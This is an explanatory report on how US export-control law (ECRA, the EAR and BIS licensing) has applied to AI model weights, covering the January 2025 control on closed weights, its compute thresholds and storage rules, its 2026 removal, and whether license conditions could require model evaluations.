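# Export controls on AI model weights as a way to require testing

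## How US export controls apply to AI models

Export controls are laws that let a government forbid people to send certain goods, software or know-how abroad, or to share them with foreigners at home, without its permission. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls on civilian items and on dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. BIS gets its authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). GAO, the audit office of Congress, says ECRA authorizes the President to regulate exports and certain high-risk activities of US persons, mainly through Commerce. BIS writes and enforces the detailed rules, called the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

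BIS has twice applied these rules to AI models themselves. In January 2025 it put the weights of the most advanced closed models on its control list under the code 4E091, an entry it removed in November 2026. In June 2026 it directed the AI company Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two of its models, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone. Neither measure was a testing law, but a government that can withhold permission to export can also set conditions for granting it. Those conditions might include evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or of how well its safeguards hold.

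### Weights, copies and access

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model gives useful output. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the weights and the model's architecture (the design that fixes how the numbers act on an input) together make up the whole working model. Anyone who has both, and enough chips, can run the model, retrain it, remove its safeguards or copy it without the developer's help, and the developer has no way to recall it.

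The developer of a closed-weight model avoids this by storing the weights on computers that it owns or rents and selling access to them. Users send prompts over the internet and receive answers, but they never see the weights, the architecture or the source code. The developer can also refuse a request or close an account. None of this applies to an open-weight model, because anyone may download the weights.

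Foreign hosting is an awkward intermediate case, in which the developer places a copy of the weights in a data center abroad and serves customers from there. The weights have left the country, but perhaps no foreigner can open the file.

"Exporting a model" could therefore mean sending a copy to a foreign company, hosting a copy abroad, letting a foreign employee open the weights in a US office, or answering a foreigner's prompt. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, attributes the current confusion to this range of meanings. Export authorities developed around discrete transfers of an identifiable item from one party to another, whereas a hosted model is a service people can use from anywhere at any time.

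### The exporter's path through the rules

BIS's *Part 732* sets out 29 steps for an exporter to follow. They depend on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what the recipient will do with it, and what else the people involved are doing. Suppose a developer in California wants to run its closed model in a data center in Norway.

A company exporting model weights must first determine whether they are "subject to the EAR". Under BIS's *Part 734*, that covers everything located in the United States and everything of US origin wherever it now is, apart from listed exclusions. An "item" can be a commodity, software or technology, and BIS defines technology as information necessary for purposes such as developing, producing or using an item, in any form, including electronic files. Weights fit this definition fairly easily. According to *Harvard Law Review*, access to the weights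 themselves is probably a release of technology, and BIS also treated weights as technology in 2025, when it classified them under "E", its letter for technology.

The most important exclusion here covers published material. Software or technology that the public can obtain and freely pass on is generally outside the EAR, and posting it on an open website is enough to qualify. Closed weights don't qualify, but being subject to the EAR is not much of a burden in itself because, as BIS points out, a license requirement has to come from another part of the rules.

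The developer next classifies the weights. Each entry on the Commerce Control List has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Exporters may choose the ECCN themselves or ask BIS, which has 14 days to answer. Each ECCN lists one or more reasons for control, such as national security or missile technology. The exporter looks up those reasons on a chart of countries, and an X for the destination country means that the export needs a license. Anything subject to the EAR but not on the list is classified as EAR99.

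Weights now probably fall into that residual class. The law firm Morrison Foerster reports in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that the rule in force since November 19, 2026 removed 4E091. (The rule's new control on remote access covers advanced chips in data centers that serve Chinese and certain other companies, not the use of models.) Unless another entry covers the California developer's weights, they are EAR99 and need no license under the chart for Norway. BIS could list weights again, and it has a temporary series of codes, 0Y521, for items whose classification it is still deciding.

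The kind of transaction matters as well, and the EAR have a separate term for each.

| Term | Meaning in the EAR | What it would look like with weights |
|---|---|---|
| Export | Sending or taking an item out of the United States | The developer transmits the file from California to Norway |
| Reexport | Sending an item from one foreign country to another | The Norwegian data center passes the file to one in Sweden |
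| Transfer (in-country) | A change of end use or end user within one foreign country | The file goes from one Norwegian company to another |
| Deemed export | Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States | An Indian citizen on a work visa opens the file in the California office |

A deemed export counts as an export to the foreign person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Citizens, lawful permanent residents and certain protected people such as refugees are not "foreign persons", so an engineer with a green card can open the file freely. A "release" happens when inspecting an item reveals technology or source code to a foreign person, or when they receive either in speech or writing. It is disputed whether chatting with a model reveals technology or source code.

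Deemed exports cover technology and source code but not object code, the form of a program that a machine executes. If a court found that weights were closer to object code than to technology, showing them to a foreign engineer in California would not be a deemed export. Sending the file to Norway would still be an export, because the definition of an export includes sending any kind of item out of the country.

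BIS also lists acts that do not count as exports. One is storing unclassified software or technology abroad, provided that the file is encrypted end to end to a federal standard or an equally effective one, no third party gets the means to decrypt it, and the company does not deliberately store it in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. An encrypted backup in Norway easily meets these conditions. It is harder for a working copy to meet them because computers ordinarily have to decrypt the weights to run the model.

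Some items made wholly abroad are also subject to the EAR under the foreign direct product rule. The rule applies to a foreign-made item that is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or that comes from a plant that is itself such a product. In the January 2025 control, BIS used a version of this rule to cover weights that developers abroad had produced with controlled advanced computing equipment.

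### When a license becomes necessary

Some license requirements apply regardless of the country chart. Of the ten "general prohibitions" in the EAR, only the first three depend on the control list. The other seven apply even to EAR99 items, unless a rule provides otherwise. They bar, among other things, dealings with people to whom BIS has denied export privileges, exports to embargoed countries, and exports for forbidden end uses. So the developer still may not send its weights to Iran, even if it may freely send them to Norway.

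BIS can also impose a license requirement on a single company by sending it an is-informed letter, which specifies the exports that now need a license. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), Commerce usually sends these letters privately to makers of chips or chipmaking equipment about particular Chinese customers that may be involved in weapons programs, often before issuing a public rule. The June 2026 directive took the same form but covered every foreign national in the world, a breadth that Just Security calls unprecedented.

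The missing ECCN therefore doesn't settle the Norwegian case. The developer needs no license today, but BIS could require one by letter at any time, without rulemaking or public comment. BIS may similarly notify a company that a foreign-made product located abroad is subject to the EAR under the foreign direct product rule.

A company that needs a license may be covered by a license exception, which is a standing permission to export if the exporter meets every stated condition. Exceptions mostly apply to license requirements that come from the control list, and generally do not override the other seven prohibitions. If no exception is available, the exporter must apply to BIS for a license or give up the export.

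### How BIS decides an application

Under *Part 750*, BIS reviews a license application by analyzing the item, its end use and the reliability of each party. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State may review any application, and have 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial. If the agencies disagree, the dispute can go through three interagency bodies and then to the President. BIS must decide the application or refer it to the President within 90 days of registering it.

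BIS's 90-day deadline leaves little time for a serious evaluation of a frontier model. But delays that the applicant agrees to, for instance to supply more information or to consider conditions BIS has proposed, do not count toward the 90 days. On a natural reading, time that a developer agreed to spend running tests would not count either.

If BIS intends to deny an application, it must first write to the applicant with its reasons and any changes that would lead it to reconsider. BIS could include further testing among those changes. The applicant then has 20 days to respond.

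A license normally lasts four years. The exporter is responsible for complying with its conditions, except those directed at another party, and breaking a condition violates the EAR. BIS may revise, suspend or revoke a license without notice. It also treats a license as void from the start if the applicant misstated or hid a material fact, which would presumably include a doctored test result. License conditions end once the item can be exported without a license, so a testing duty imposed as a license condition would last no longer than the license requirement itself.

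### Where a duty to test could come from

Export law contains no general duty to test. According to BIS, license requirements depend solely on an item's classification, destination, end user and end use, and on the conduct of US persons. An AI model's behavior in an evaluation is not a separate factor. The duty to investigate concerns the customer, and an exporter need not check what its customer says unless there are warning signs or a rule expressly requires it.

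BIS could write an ECCN based on a measured capability, and developers would then have to measure that capability to classify their models correctly. The classification would still matter only because it could trigger a license requirement. Any duty to test must therefore come from a license or from the conditions of a license exception.

US export controls already require third-party testing for some hardware. A January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) sets out what exporters must show to get a license for certain advanced chips bound for China, including that their shipments to China and Macau stay at or below half of what they ship to US customers. The rule also requires a qualified third-party laboratory to check every shipment before it leaves the United States and confirm that the chips have the capabilities described in the application. Confirming a chip's specifications is much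 simpler than finding out whether a model can help someone build a weapon, but the rule's legal form is close to what a testing requirement for model weights would need.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, is part of the Commerce Department, as is BIS. It tests frontier models before release under agreements with the major developers, and Hoefer notes that it has also examined what they can do with their safeguards removed. BIS, not CAISI, issues export licenses. BIS may consult other agencies on any application, but the EAR don't give CAISI a set role in the review. Hoefer says the missing piece is a published standard that would link particular findings to particular restrictions.

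The case for using export controls to require testing can be set out as six premises:

1. Model weights are an item that the EAR can cover.
2. The weights in question are unpublished.
3. What the developer wants to do with them is an export, reexport, transfer or deemed export.
4. That transaction requires a license.
5. BIS may make its permission depend on evaluations.
6. ECRA and the Constitution allow BIS to do so.

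If all six conditions hold, BIS can refuse to let a model go abroad until someone has tested it. The argument fails if any one of them is false, and some are less certain than others. The first two seem to hold for closed weights, but the second clearly fails for open ones. The third is easy to establish when a file crosses a border, but doubtful when only prompts and answers do. BIS largely controls whether the fourth holds. It has been false for most destinations since BIS dropped 4E091, but BIS can make it true for a single company overnight by sending an is-informed letter, provided the letter is lawful. The chip rule lends some support to the fifth but doesn't settle the sixth, because a laboratory's check on a hardware shipment raises few of the free-speech questions that come with software and information.

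## The January 2025 control on closed model weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) took effect on January 13, 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Most of its 41 pages deal with chips, but it also created ECCN 4E091, which required companies to get a license to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to any country.

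Exporters had until May 15, 2025 to start complying. That month BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. So the license requirement barely operated. The rule is still BIS's most detailed attempt to define which weights need controlling and what a company must do before exporting them, and testing played only a small part in it.

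### Why BIS controlled weights

BIS started from US agencies' fears about how people might use a capable model, including warnings from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence about military uses, cyberattacks, mass surveillance, and help for non-experts in building weapons of mass destruction. BIS then looked for the part of an AI system that a government could usefully withhold. It reasoned that architectures and supporting code are often public or fairly easy to reverse engineer, but produce meaningless output without the weights. Weights are much harder to reproduce because training them takes vast amounts of data and thousands of advanced chips running for months.

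BIS was already restricting chips to make it harder for countries such as China to train advanced models, but that does little good if those countries can easily get the finished weights. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast discussion of the new rule, Lennart Heim of the research organization RAND pointed out that a thief who has the weights no longer needs the chips.

Anyone with the weights can copy them and remove the safeguards, so a single loss is hard to undo. BIS argued that a terrorist group that obtained an advanced model's weights even once could have the model's full abilities permanently. It also thought that sending weights to any foreign country increased the risk of theft, even if that country was an ally with good export controls.

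BIS did not want to keep every model in the United States, because US developers may need to store models abroad to serve foreign customers well, and because BIS treats the country's lead in AI as a security interest in its own right. For the same reasons, it put no new restriction on using a model through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send prompts to the model. BIS controlled where the weights were stored, so a customer in Brazil could keep using a model over the internet.

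### Counting training operations

4E091 covered the weights, which BIS also calls parameters, of any closed model trained with 10^26 or more operations.

BIS called compute, the number of operations used in training, a reasonable proxy for a model's performance. In its view, researchers generally agreed that more compute goes with better performance for a given architecture. Compute is also a practical measure because developers set a compute budget before training, so a company could usually tell in advance whether its model would reach the threshold. Performance is not the same as danger, however. BIS also admitted that better measures of capability might appear, and promised to consider them.

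BIS had two reasons for choosing 10^26. First, weights of smaller models were already stored all over the world and available from foreign developers, so a control on them would have achieved little. Second, technical experts across the government agreed that the next generation of models, trained with about 10^26 operations, would make dangerous activities significantly easier. The second reason is a forecast, and BIS did not tie the number to the results of any particular test. Heim told ChinaTalk that training such a model would cost more than $100 million in compute, on hardware probably worth $1 billion.

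The technical notes in the rule show how to count. When a model processes a piece of training data, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working backward through the model to find out how to adjust the parameters takes four more. For N parameters and D pieces of data, the total is therefore about 6 × N × D. With a language model the pieces are tokens, which are words or parts of words. Two examples:

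- A model with 1 trillion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens, takes 6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations. 4E091 covers it.
- A model with 400 billion parameters, trained on the same tokens, takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 4.8 × 10^25 operations. It falls below the threshold.

The estimate assumes that a model uses every parameter for every token. Some language models use only part of their parameters for each token, so they need fewer operations than their full size suggests.

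Companies had to count operations from the main training run, fine-tuning and other later training, but not from collecting and curating data. BIS also anticipated that developers could avoid the threshold by training a smaller model on text generated by a bigger one. If more than a tenth of a model's training operations used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to add the operations used to generate that data. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations used to train it as well.

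Suppose 15% of the 400-billion-parameter model's training text, or 3 trillion tokens, came from the closed trillion-parameter model. Generating that text takes about 2 × 10^12 × (3 × 10^12) = 6 × 10^24 operations. The smaller model's count becomes 4.8 × 10^25 + 6 × 10^24 + 1.2 × 10^26, or about 1.7 × 10^26, well over the threshold.

### The moving floor

BIS left published weights out of 4E091, in line with the general exclusion for published items. It knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it judged that for the time being the benefits of open models outweighed their risks. Small research groups could use the models to study safety, for instance, and governments could examine them directly.

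If anyone can download a strong open model, nobody has much reason to steal a weaker closed one, and requiring a license for the closed model only burdens its developer. BIS therefore exempted closed models below a threshold that would rise as open models improved.

The binding note sets the floor by comparing training operations. It exempted a closed model if its developer had trained it with fewer operations than it would take to match the best published model on an aggregate of widely used benchmarks, using the most efficient published training methods. 4E091 therefore covered a closed model only if its training operations reached both that number and 10^26. BIS's explanatory text can mislead readers about the floor because it describes the exempt models as those less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model.

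Suppose somebody publishes a model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations. If the most efficient published methods would also need that many, F is 1.5 × 10^26, and the closed trillion-parameter model, at 1.2 × 10^26, no longer needs a license. But if the publisher trained inefficiently, and others could match the result with 10^26 operations, F is 10^26 and the closed model still needs a license. BIS added that F should not fall as algorithms improve, so a more efficient method discovered later would not make a model need a license again.

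Because the note counts training operations, it could have exempted closed models that were more capable than any open one. BIS observed that closed developers get more capability from the same compute by using unpublished methods. With F at 1.5 × 10^26, a closed model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations would be exempt even if such methods had made it clearly better than the published model. The note also applied no matter who had published the open model, so a Chinese developer could have lifted the license requirement on some American models by releasing a strong open model.

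BIS separately exempted models that a company made by training an open model further without publishing the result, unless the additional training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of F, whichever was higher. (BIS's explanatory text gives the first figure as 2 × 10^25, but the figure in the control list entry is binding.) With F at 1.5 × 10^26, a company could add up to 3.75 × 10^25 operations and keep the exemption.

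If the best published model had instead taken 9 × 10^25 operations to train, and F was the same, the allowance would be 2.5 × 10^25. A company that trained that model further with another 3 × 10^25 operations would exceed the allowance and bring the total to 1.2 × 10^26. It would then need a license to export the new weights, unless it published them.

### Which exports needed permission

BIS required a license for every foreign destination, including allies, but exempted most American and allied companies through a license exception. The exception depended on a list of 19 places: the United States, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia, New Zealand, the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden.

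License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization let a company send covered weights without applying to BIS if the recipient and its ultimate parent company were headquartered in a listed place. The recipient could be located anywhere except Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. The facility that stored the weights also had to meet BIS's security conditions. The exception required a signed certificate from the recipient in advance for exports of chips but not of weights.

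Companies based elsewhere could not receive weights under the exception and were unlikely to get a license. The binding text set a presumption of denial for end users that were headquartered, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered, outside the listed countries. This means BIS refuses by default, and the applicant has to give it a reason to approve.

BIS described this policy inconsistently. In one passage, it applied the presumption of denial to every license application for covered weights. In another, it applied that presumption only to destinations off the list and a presumption of approval to destinations on it. *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, from the law firm Wiley, summarizes the rule in the second way. The binding text makes the presumption of denial depend only on where the end user is based, and it contains no presumption of approval for weights.

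For a developer based in California with a covered model, the binding text would have worked like this:

| Where the developer wants to send the weights | Result |
|---|---|
| Its own data center in Norway | No application needed if storage meets the security conditions |
| Its own data center in Brazil | No application needed if storage meets the security conditions |
| A Brazilian company in Brazil | License needed, with a presumption of denial |
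| A Brazilian company's subsidiary in Norway | License needed, with a presumption of denial |
| Its own data center in China | License needed, with no stated presumption |

The server's location therefore mattered less than the nationality of the company that owned it. An American company could run the model on its own servers in Brazil, but a Brazilian customer would still have almost no chance of getting the weights.

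BIS also dropped this license requirement for deemed exports to permanent regular employees of companies based in a listed place, so the California developer could let an Indian engineer on its permanent staff open the file without a license.

### Models trained abroad or on rented computers

A control on American weights alone would have left foreign developers free to train comparable models on equipment made with American technology and send them anywhere. BIS therefore extended 4E091 through the foreign direct product rule. It treated advanced chips and servers as major components of a "plant" that produces weights. If a developer abroad trained a covered model on such equipment that was subject to the EAR, the weights were also subject to the EAR, whatever their destination.

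A French company that trained a covered model in Paris on advanced Nvidia chips would thus have had to follow US rules before sending the weights to its own data center in Spain, though it could have used the license exception. A company based in the United Arab Emirates could not have used the exception and would have needed a US license to move its weights from Abu Dhabi to Kenya, even if no American had worked on the model. The weights would have stayed controlled even if the company fine-tuned or compressed the model on uncontrolled computers. The rule did not cover weights trained from the start on equipment outside the EAR.

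Foreign companies can also rent computers in the United States. A cloud provider might train a model for the American subsidiary of a foreign company and hand over the weights, which the subsidiary could then send to its parent. BIS added a warning about this, red flag 28, to its guidance for exporters. It applied to any provider helping to train a covered model for a customer that was headquartered, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered, outside the listed places. BIS saw a substantial risk that such a customer would export the weights, and the provider could then have aided a violation.

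The provider was supposed to ask whether the customer intended to export the model, but did not have to ask what the model could do. If the customer intended to export it, the provider had to apply for a license or tell the customer to get one.

### Secure storage without capability tests

The security conditions in the license exception came from three paragraphs of BIS's guidelines for data centers. As the exception was worded, they applied equally in Norway and Brazil, although BIS elsewhere describes them as protection for riskier destinations. Companies had until January 15, 2026, to comply.

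The data center had to meet a federal computer-security standard, NIST 800-53, at the High level defined by FedRAMP, the government's cloud security program. An accredited outside assessor had to attest to this every year. The operator had to treat advanced weights as the most sensitive information, and to have procedures against tampering and against seizure of the chips. The core server areas could not have windows. The site needed either a round-the-clock guard patrol or an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response time.

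BIS added conditions specific to AI. The operator had to store the weights on machines that no other organization used and log how people used the system. It also had to limit how fast data could leave through any interface with access to the weights. If the permitted speed would allow someone to extract the weights within six months, the operator could provide access only through a narrow, well-secured API.

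That six-month test is stricter than it sounds. A model with 1 trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, is a 2-terabyte file. Over six months, the cutoff comes to roughly 127 kilobytes a second, which is slow even for a home internet connection.

The remaining conditions concerned staff. The operator had to vet people before giving them unescorted access to the data center. It had to exclude anyone who was on a US sanctions list or had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of an embargoed country. People who had worked for companies based in those countries needed extra vetting. The operator also had to run a program to detect insider threats. Heim told ChinaTalk that explicit security requirements for protecting weights were unprecedented.

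These conditions all protect the model weights from theft or tampering, but none requires anyone to find out whether the model can help build a weapon or how well its safeguards hold. The government guidance on secure deployment that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) incorporated may call for some testing of how a system withstands attack, but that testing also concerns security. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) gives an open-ended list of what the data-center guidelines would require. The list covers ownership, chips and data, AI-specific cybersecurity, supply chains and personnel, but does not include model evaluations.

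BIS even ruled out extra requirements for the biggest cloud companies when they applied to its program for "validated end users", data-center operators that it vetted in advance so that they could receive chips without separate licenses. The program's guidelines also governed where these operators could store covered weights. If an operator based in a listed place wanted authorization to build around the world, BIS committed to requiring nothing beyond the published guidelines when granting the original application. It could not have made evaluations a condition of joining without first changing the rule. For operators seeking authorization for a single country, BIS could add requirements according to the risks of the location.

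The rule set no fixed list of conditions for an individual license to export weights. BIS said it would review applications according to the sensitivity of the destination, the performance of the model and the security measures that the recipient agreed to. It added that a worldwide license requirement would let it impose conditions on lower-risk exports too. Because performance was relevant to its decision, BIS could probably have asked an applicant for test results, and it might have made further testing a condition of the license. But the rule did not require BIS to do either, and applicants had no standing duty to evaluate their models.

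Benchmarks had a role in setting the moving floor, because someone had to work out which published model was the most advanced and how many operations it would take to match it. BIS gave the US AI Safety Institute (since renamed CAISI) and the Department of Energy an advisory role in this. They could issue technical opinions, and an exporter could rely on those opinions, or on guidance from BIS, to decide for itself whether its model was exempt. The exporter could also ask BIS for a classification.

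The AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy had a limited role. The binding note let exporters rely on these bodies' opinions "should such opinions have been published", but it did not require either body to publish any. The benchmarks measured general ability and were needed only for published models. An exporter could classify its own closed model by counting operations, without any benchmark scores. The note also did not give the AI Safety Institute a say in individual licenses. The Department of Energy already had a say because it reviews export applications.

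BIS hoped that the control would allow time for safety work, but it didn't require anyone to use the time that way. Among the control's benefits, BIS listed a fuller understanding of the risks of each generation of models, and the development of safety mitigations, before the weights spread around the world.

### The argument over the control

BIS issued the rule without first asking for public comments, as ECRA allows, and invited them afterwards. The docket record of the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) shows 67 comments. Companies also attacked the rule in press statements, and Heim said that export controls had not faced such a public backlash before.

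Much of the money at stake was in chips. Nvidia sells them and Oracle builds them into systems for customers, and the speakers on ChinaTalk expected both companies to be among the hardest hit. Jimmy Goodrich, a consultant for RAND, described the broader complaint, which applies to weights as well, as an industry's natural dislike of new oversight of its customers and its security. He said that carmakers had once opposed seat belts and that companies had claimed they couldn't operate under the law against bribing foreign officials, but that they adapted after the laws passed. Heim wondered whether some companies were protesting mainly because the incoming administration might drop the rule.

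These replies address motives and don't show that the control's benefits justified its burden. The better defense is that the burden of the control on weights was probably low. Heim pointed to the broad exemptions: all open models were excluded, and no model in the public domain had yet crossed the threshold. The license exception let American labs serve foreign customers from nearby data centers, to cut delays or satisfy local data rules, if those centers were secure. Goodrich noted that the large cloud companies already had FedRAMP certification and many lawyers. Smaller operators would have found the conditions harder to meet. The burden was heaviest for companies based outside the listed places, which could use American models but had little prospect of holding the weights.

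*The Open Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected from the other direction that BIS had created the first export classification for model weights and then exempted most weights from it. An American company might have to keep its weights in a guarded, windowless room, yet BIS wrote in the same guidelines that they did not prevent intentional publication, so the company could have posted the file on a public website instead.

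BIS reasoned that in early 2025 the most advanced closed models were more powerful than the open ones and their developers guarded the weights closely, so theft or careless transfer was the more likely way for someone to obtain a dangerous model. It also said that the government would keep monitoring open models and might act if the risks grew. If open models did catch up, however, the control's threshold would rise and exempt closed models below it. That makes sense if the aim is to prevent theft, because nobody needs to steal a model when they can download one as powerful. But it works badly as a way to get dangerous models tested before they spread, because the license requirement would weaken just as powerful models became widely available.

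The threshold would also have needed regular revision. Heim said of the chip controls that exponentially improving technology will eventually cross any fixed line, and a fixed number of training operations has the same problem. In the RAND study *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, Sytsma (2026) argues that once someone has demonstrated a frontier capability, the cost of reproducing it tends to fall as hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads, so more and more actors find it worth acquiring. Keeping one set of weights at home can delay that spread but can't stop it. BIS seems to have accepted this, since it expected increasingly powerful models to keep appearing abroad and spoke of letting the technology spread in stages.

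Some lawyers expected the policy to survive the change of government. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), which the firm sent to clients on January 30, argued that the rule came from a broad interagency process and from concerns that would continue to motivate Trump administration officials. It advised companies to start preparing for licenses and exceptions. Within four months, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule.

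## The rescission and the rules left in force

BIS announced the rescission on May 13, 2025, but left 4E091 in the regulations until November 19, 2026. For the eighteen months in between, the rule still legally bound exporters, though the government had promised not to enforce it.

### The announcement and its reasons

BIS's press release was unclear about what had happened. According to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), BIS wrote in a PDF dated May 12 that Commerce had "initiated" a rescission, but wrote on the May 13 web page that Commerce had "announced" one. Commerce later told GAO that it had only begun the process of making a new rule, and that the framework would stay in the Code of Federal Regulations until that process ended.

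Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary of Commerce who runs BIS, issued the order not to enforce the framework. The order took effect immediately, two days before companies would have had to start complying.

Commerce called the framework's policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and said it was acting to keep the United States ahead in AI. It told GAO that the framework would have badly harmed American industry. In a statement quoted in Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, Kessler said the new aim was to share American AI with trusted countries while keeping it from adversaries. The Biden administration had stated a similar aim, so the two administrations mostly disagreed about which countries to trust and how much paperwork to require of them.

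Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* suggests that BIS had accepted, at least for the time being, its critics' argument that the restrictions would weaken American companies abroad and leave a gap for foreign competitors to fill. The firm also mentions press reports that the rescission coincided with President Trump's visit to the United Arab Emirates, when the two countries announced a huge AI campus there that would reportedly need hundreds of thousands of advanced chips.

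These are mainly arguments about selling chips. Morrison Foerster observed at the time that BIS had not specifically addressed the control on weights, and that it was unclear whether that control would disappear or return in another form. The rescission is therefore weak evidence that BIS thought controlling weights was a mistake.

### Eighteen months on the books

If the California developer had sent covered weights to a company in Brazil in September 2025, the regulations would still have required a license, with a presumption of denial, but BIS had said it would not act on a violation. The law firm Pillsbury nevertheless advised exporters in 2026 to keep checking their transactions against the framework, because the government has five years to bring a case under ECRA. A later administration could in principle have pursued the developer until September 2030. The developer would have had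 a decent defense, since it had arguably relied on BIS's press release.

Pillsbury also warned about General Prohibition 10, which bars people from dealing in an item when they know someone has exported it illegally or is about to. A cloud company that knowingly stored the Brazilian company's copy might therefore also have risked a violation.

Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO in November 2025 whether Commerce should have sent its announcement to Congress. Under the Congressional Review Act, an agency must submit a new rule to both houses and to the head of GAO before the rule can take effect, and Congress can then vote it down. GAO decided in May 2026 that the planned rescission was not yet a final action, so Commerce did not have to submit it. But the order not to enforce was final, applied to everyone, and counted as a rule in its own right.

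Commerce had argued that it was only using its discretion over enforcement. GAO contrasted the order with the Department of Education's year of leniency for student borrowers, who still owed every payment and accrued interest. Commerce had suspended the obligations themselves, and had told GAO that this would greatly benefit the market. According to Pillsbury, GAO confirmed that BIS had never submitted the order to Congress. GAO cannot make Commerce enforce anything, so exporters saw little practical change, but its decision made clear that 4E091 was still law.

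BIS had meanwhile tried to complete the rescission by sending a final rule to the White House for review on February 26, 2026, but it withdrew the rule about two weeks later (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026). The government's agenda entry for the rule had described a plan to rescind "portions" of the framework and replace them with a simpler system for deploying American AI abroad.

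BIS formally removed the framework in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule, meaning one that takes effect before the agency has considered public comments. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, which suggests that BIS no longer makes this policy alone. According to the rule's summary, the framework "has never been enforced". A rule can apply without being enforced, so the September 2025 export would still have lacked a required license, but a prosecution over it now seems very unlikely.

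### What now applies to closed weights

The November rule removed 4E091 and most of the rest of the framework. According to Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an investment newsletter, BIS also deleted the license requirement for weights, the definition of "model weights", the foreign direct product rule for weights trained abroad, red flag 28, and the license exception for American and allied companies. Morrison Foerster says BIS kept two parts, both about chips: a license exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing items.

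The French company that trains a model in Paris on Nvidia chips can therefore move the weights to Spain without following the deleted rule. The control list has no specific entry for model weights, so the weights of a general-purpose closed model most naturally count as EAR99, the class for unlisted items. A specialized model might still fall under another entry, because the list covers technology for developing many weapons-related items.

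The table compares the two positions for a general-purpose model above the 2025 threshold. It applies if the weights are EAR99, BIS has not sent the developer an is-informed letter, and the developer knows of no forbidden use or user except where noted.

| What the developer does with the weights | January 2025 text | Since November 19, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs them in its own data center in Norway | No application needed if storage is secure | No license |
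| Gives them to a company in Brazil | License, with a presumption of denial | No license |
| Gives them to an ordinary commercial company in China | License, with a presumption of denial | No license |
| Gives them to a Chinese military-intelligence agency | License, with a presumption of denial | License |

The storage conditions ended with the license exception that imposed them, so BIS no longer requires the Norwegian data center to keep its server rooms windowless.

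The last row of the table depends on the catch-all controls in Part 744 of the EAR. They require a license for any item, listed or not, if the exporter knows that it is going to certain military-intelligence or weapons-of-mass-destruction uses or users. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability that the item is going there, and an exporter cannot avoid the requirement by ignoring the evidence. The controls also cover Americans who support such activities without exporting anything.

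In a policy statement issued with the May 2025 announcement, BIS explained how these controls apply to training AI models for organizations based in China, other arms-embargoed countries or Macau. According to Akin Gump's summary, anyone who supplies advanced chips for such training, or helps with it, may need a license if they know that the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. BIS may also add foreign companies that do such training to the Entity List, its list of foreign parties subject to special license requirements, even if they have broken no rule.

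In Morrison Foerster's two-step analysis, a company first asks whether the chips or support will help train a model for a customer based in one of those places. If so, that is a warning sign, and the company must then find out whether it has "knowledge" of a forbidden use. A US engineer hired to fine-tune a model for a Chinese hospital chain would have to investigate the client but would not necessarily need a license.

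The policy statement is about chips and training, and does not set a separate rule for exporting finished weights. The catch-all controls it interprets still apply to weights as they do to any other item, and the rescission left those controls in place because they predate the framework. But they give developers little reason to evaluate a model, because a developer's duty under them depends mainly on what it knows about the recipient.

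The Entity List can also block exports of EAR99 weights, because BIS requires a license to send many of the listed parties anything subject to the EAR. In September 2025 BIS expanded its end-user controls to cover affiliates of certain listed parties, then suspended the change. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) keeps it suspended until January 10, 2027. Until then, a developer does not need a license merely because an unlisted recipient is affiliated with a listed company.

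Foreign hosting carries a further risk from the hardware. BIS also warned in May 2025 that using certain advanced Chinese chips, including Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D, may violate General Prohibition 10 anywhere in the world, because someone probably broke US export rules in designing or making them. A developer that ran its model on such chips in a foreign data center could therefore break the rules even if the weights needed no license. BIS made an exception for people who obtain a chip solely to test what it can do.

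### The new control on computing power

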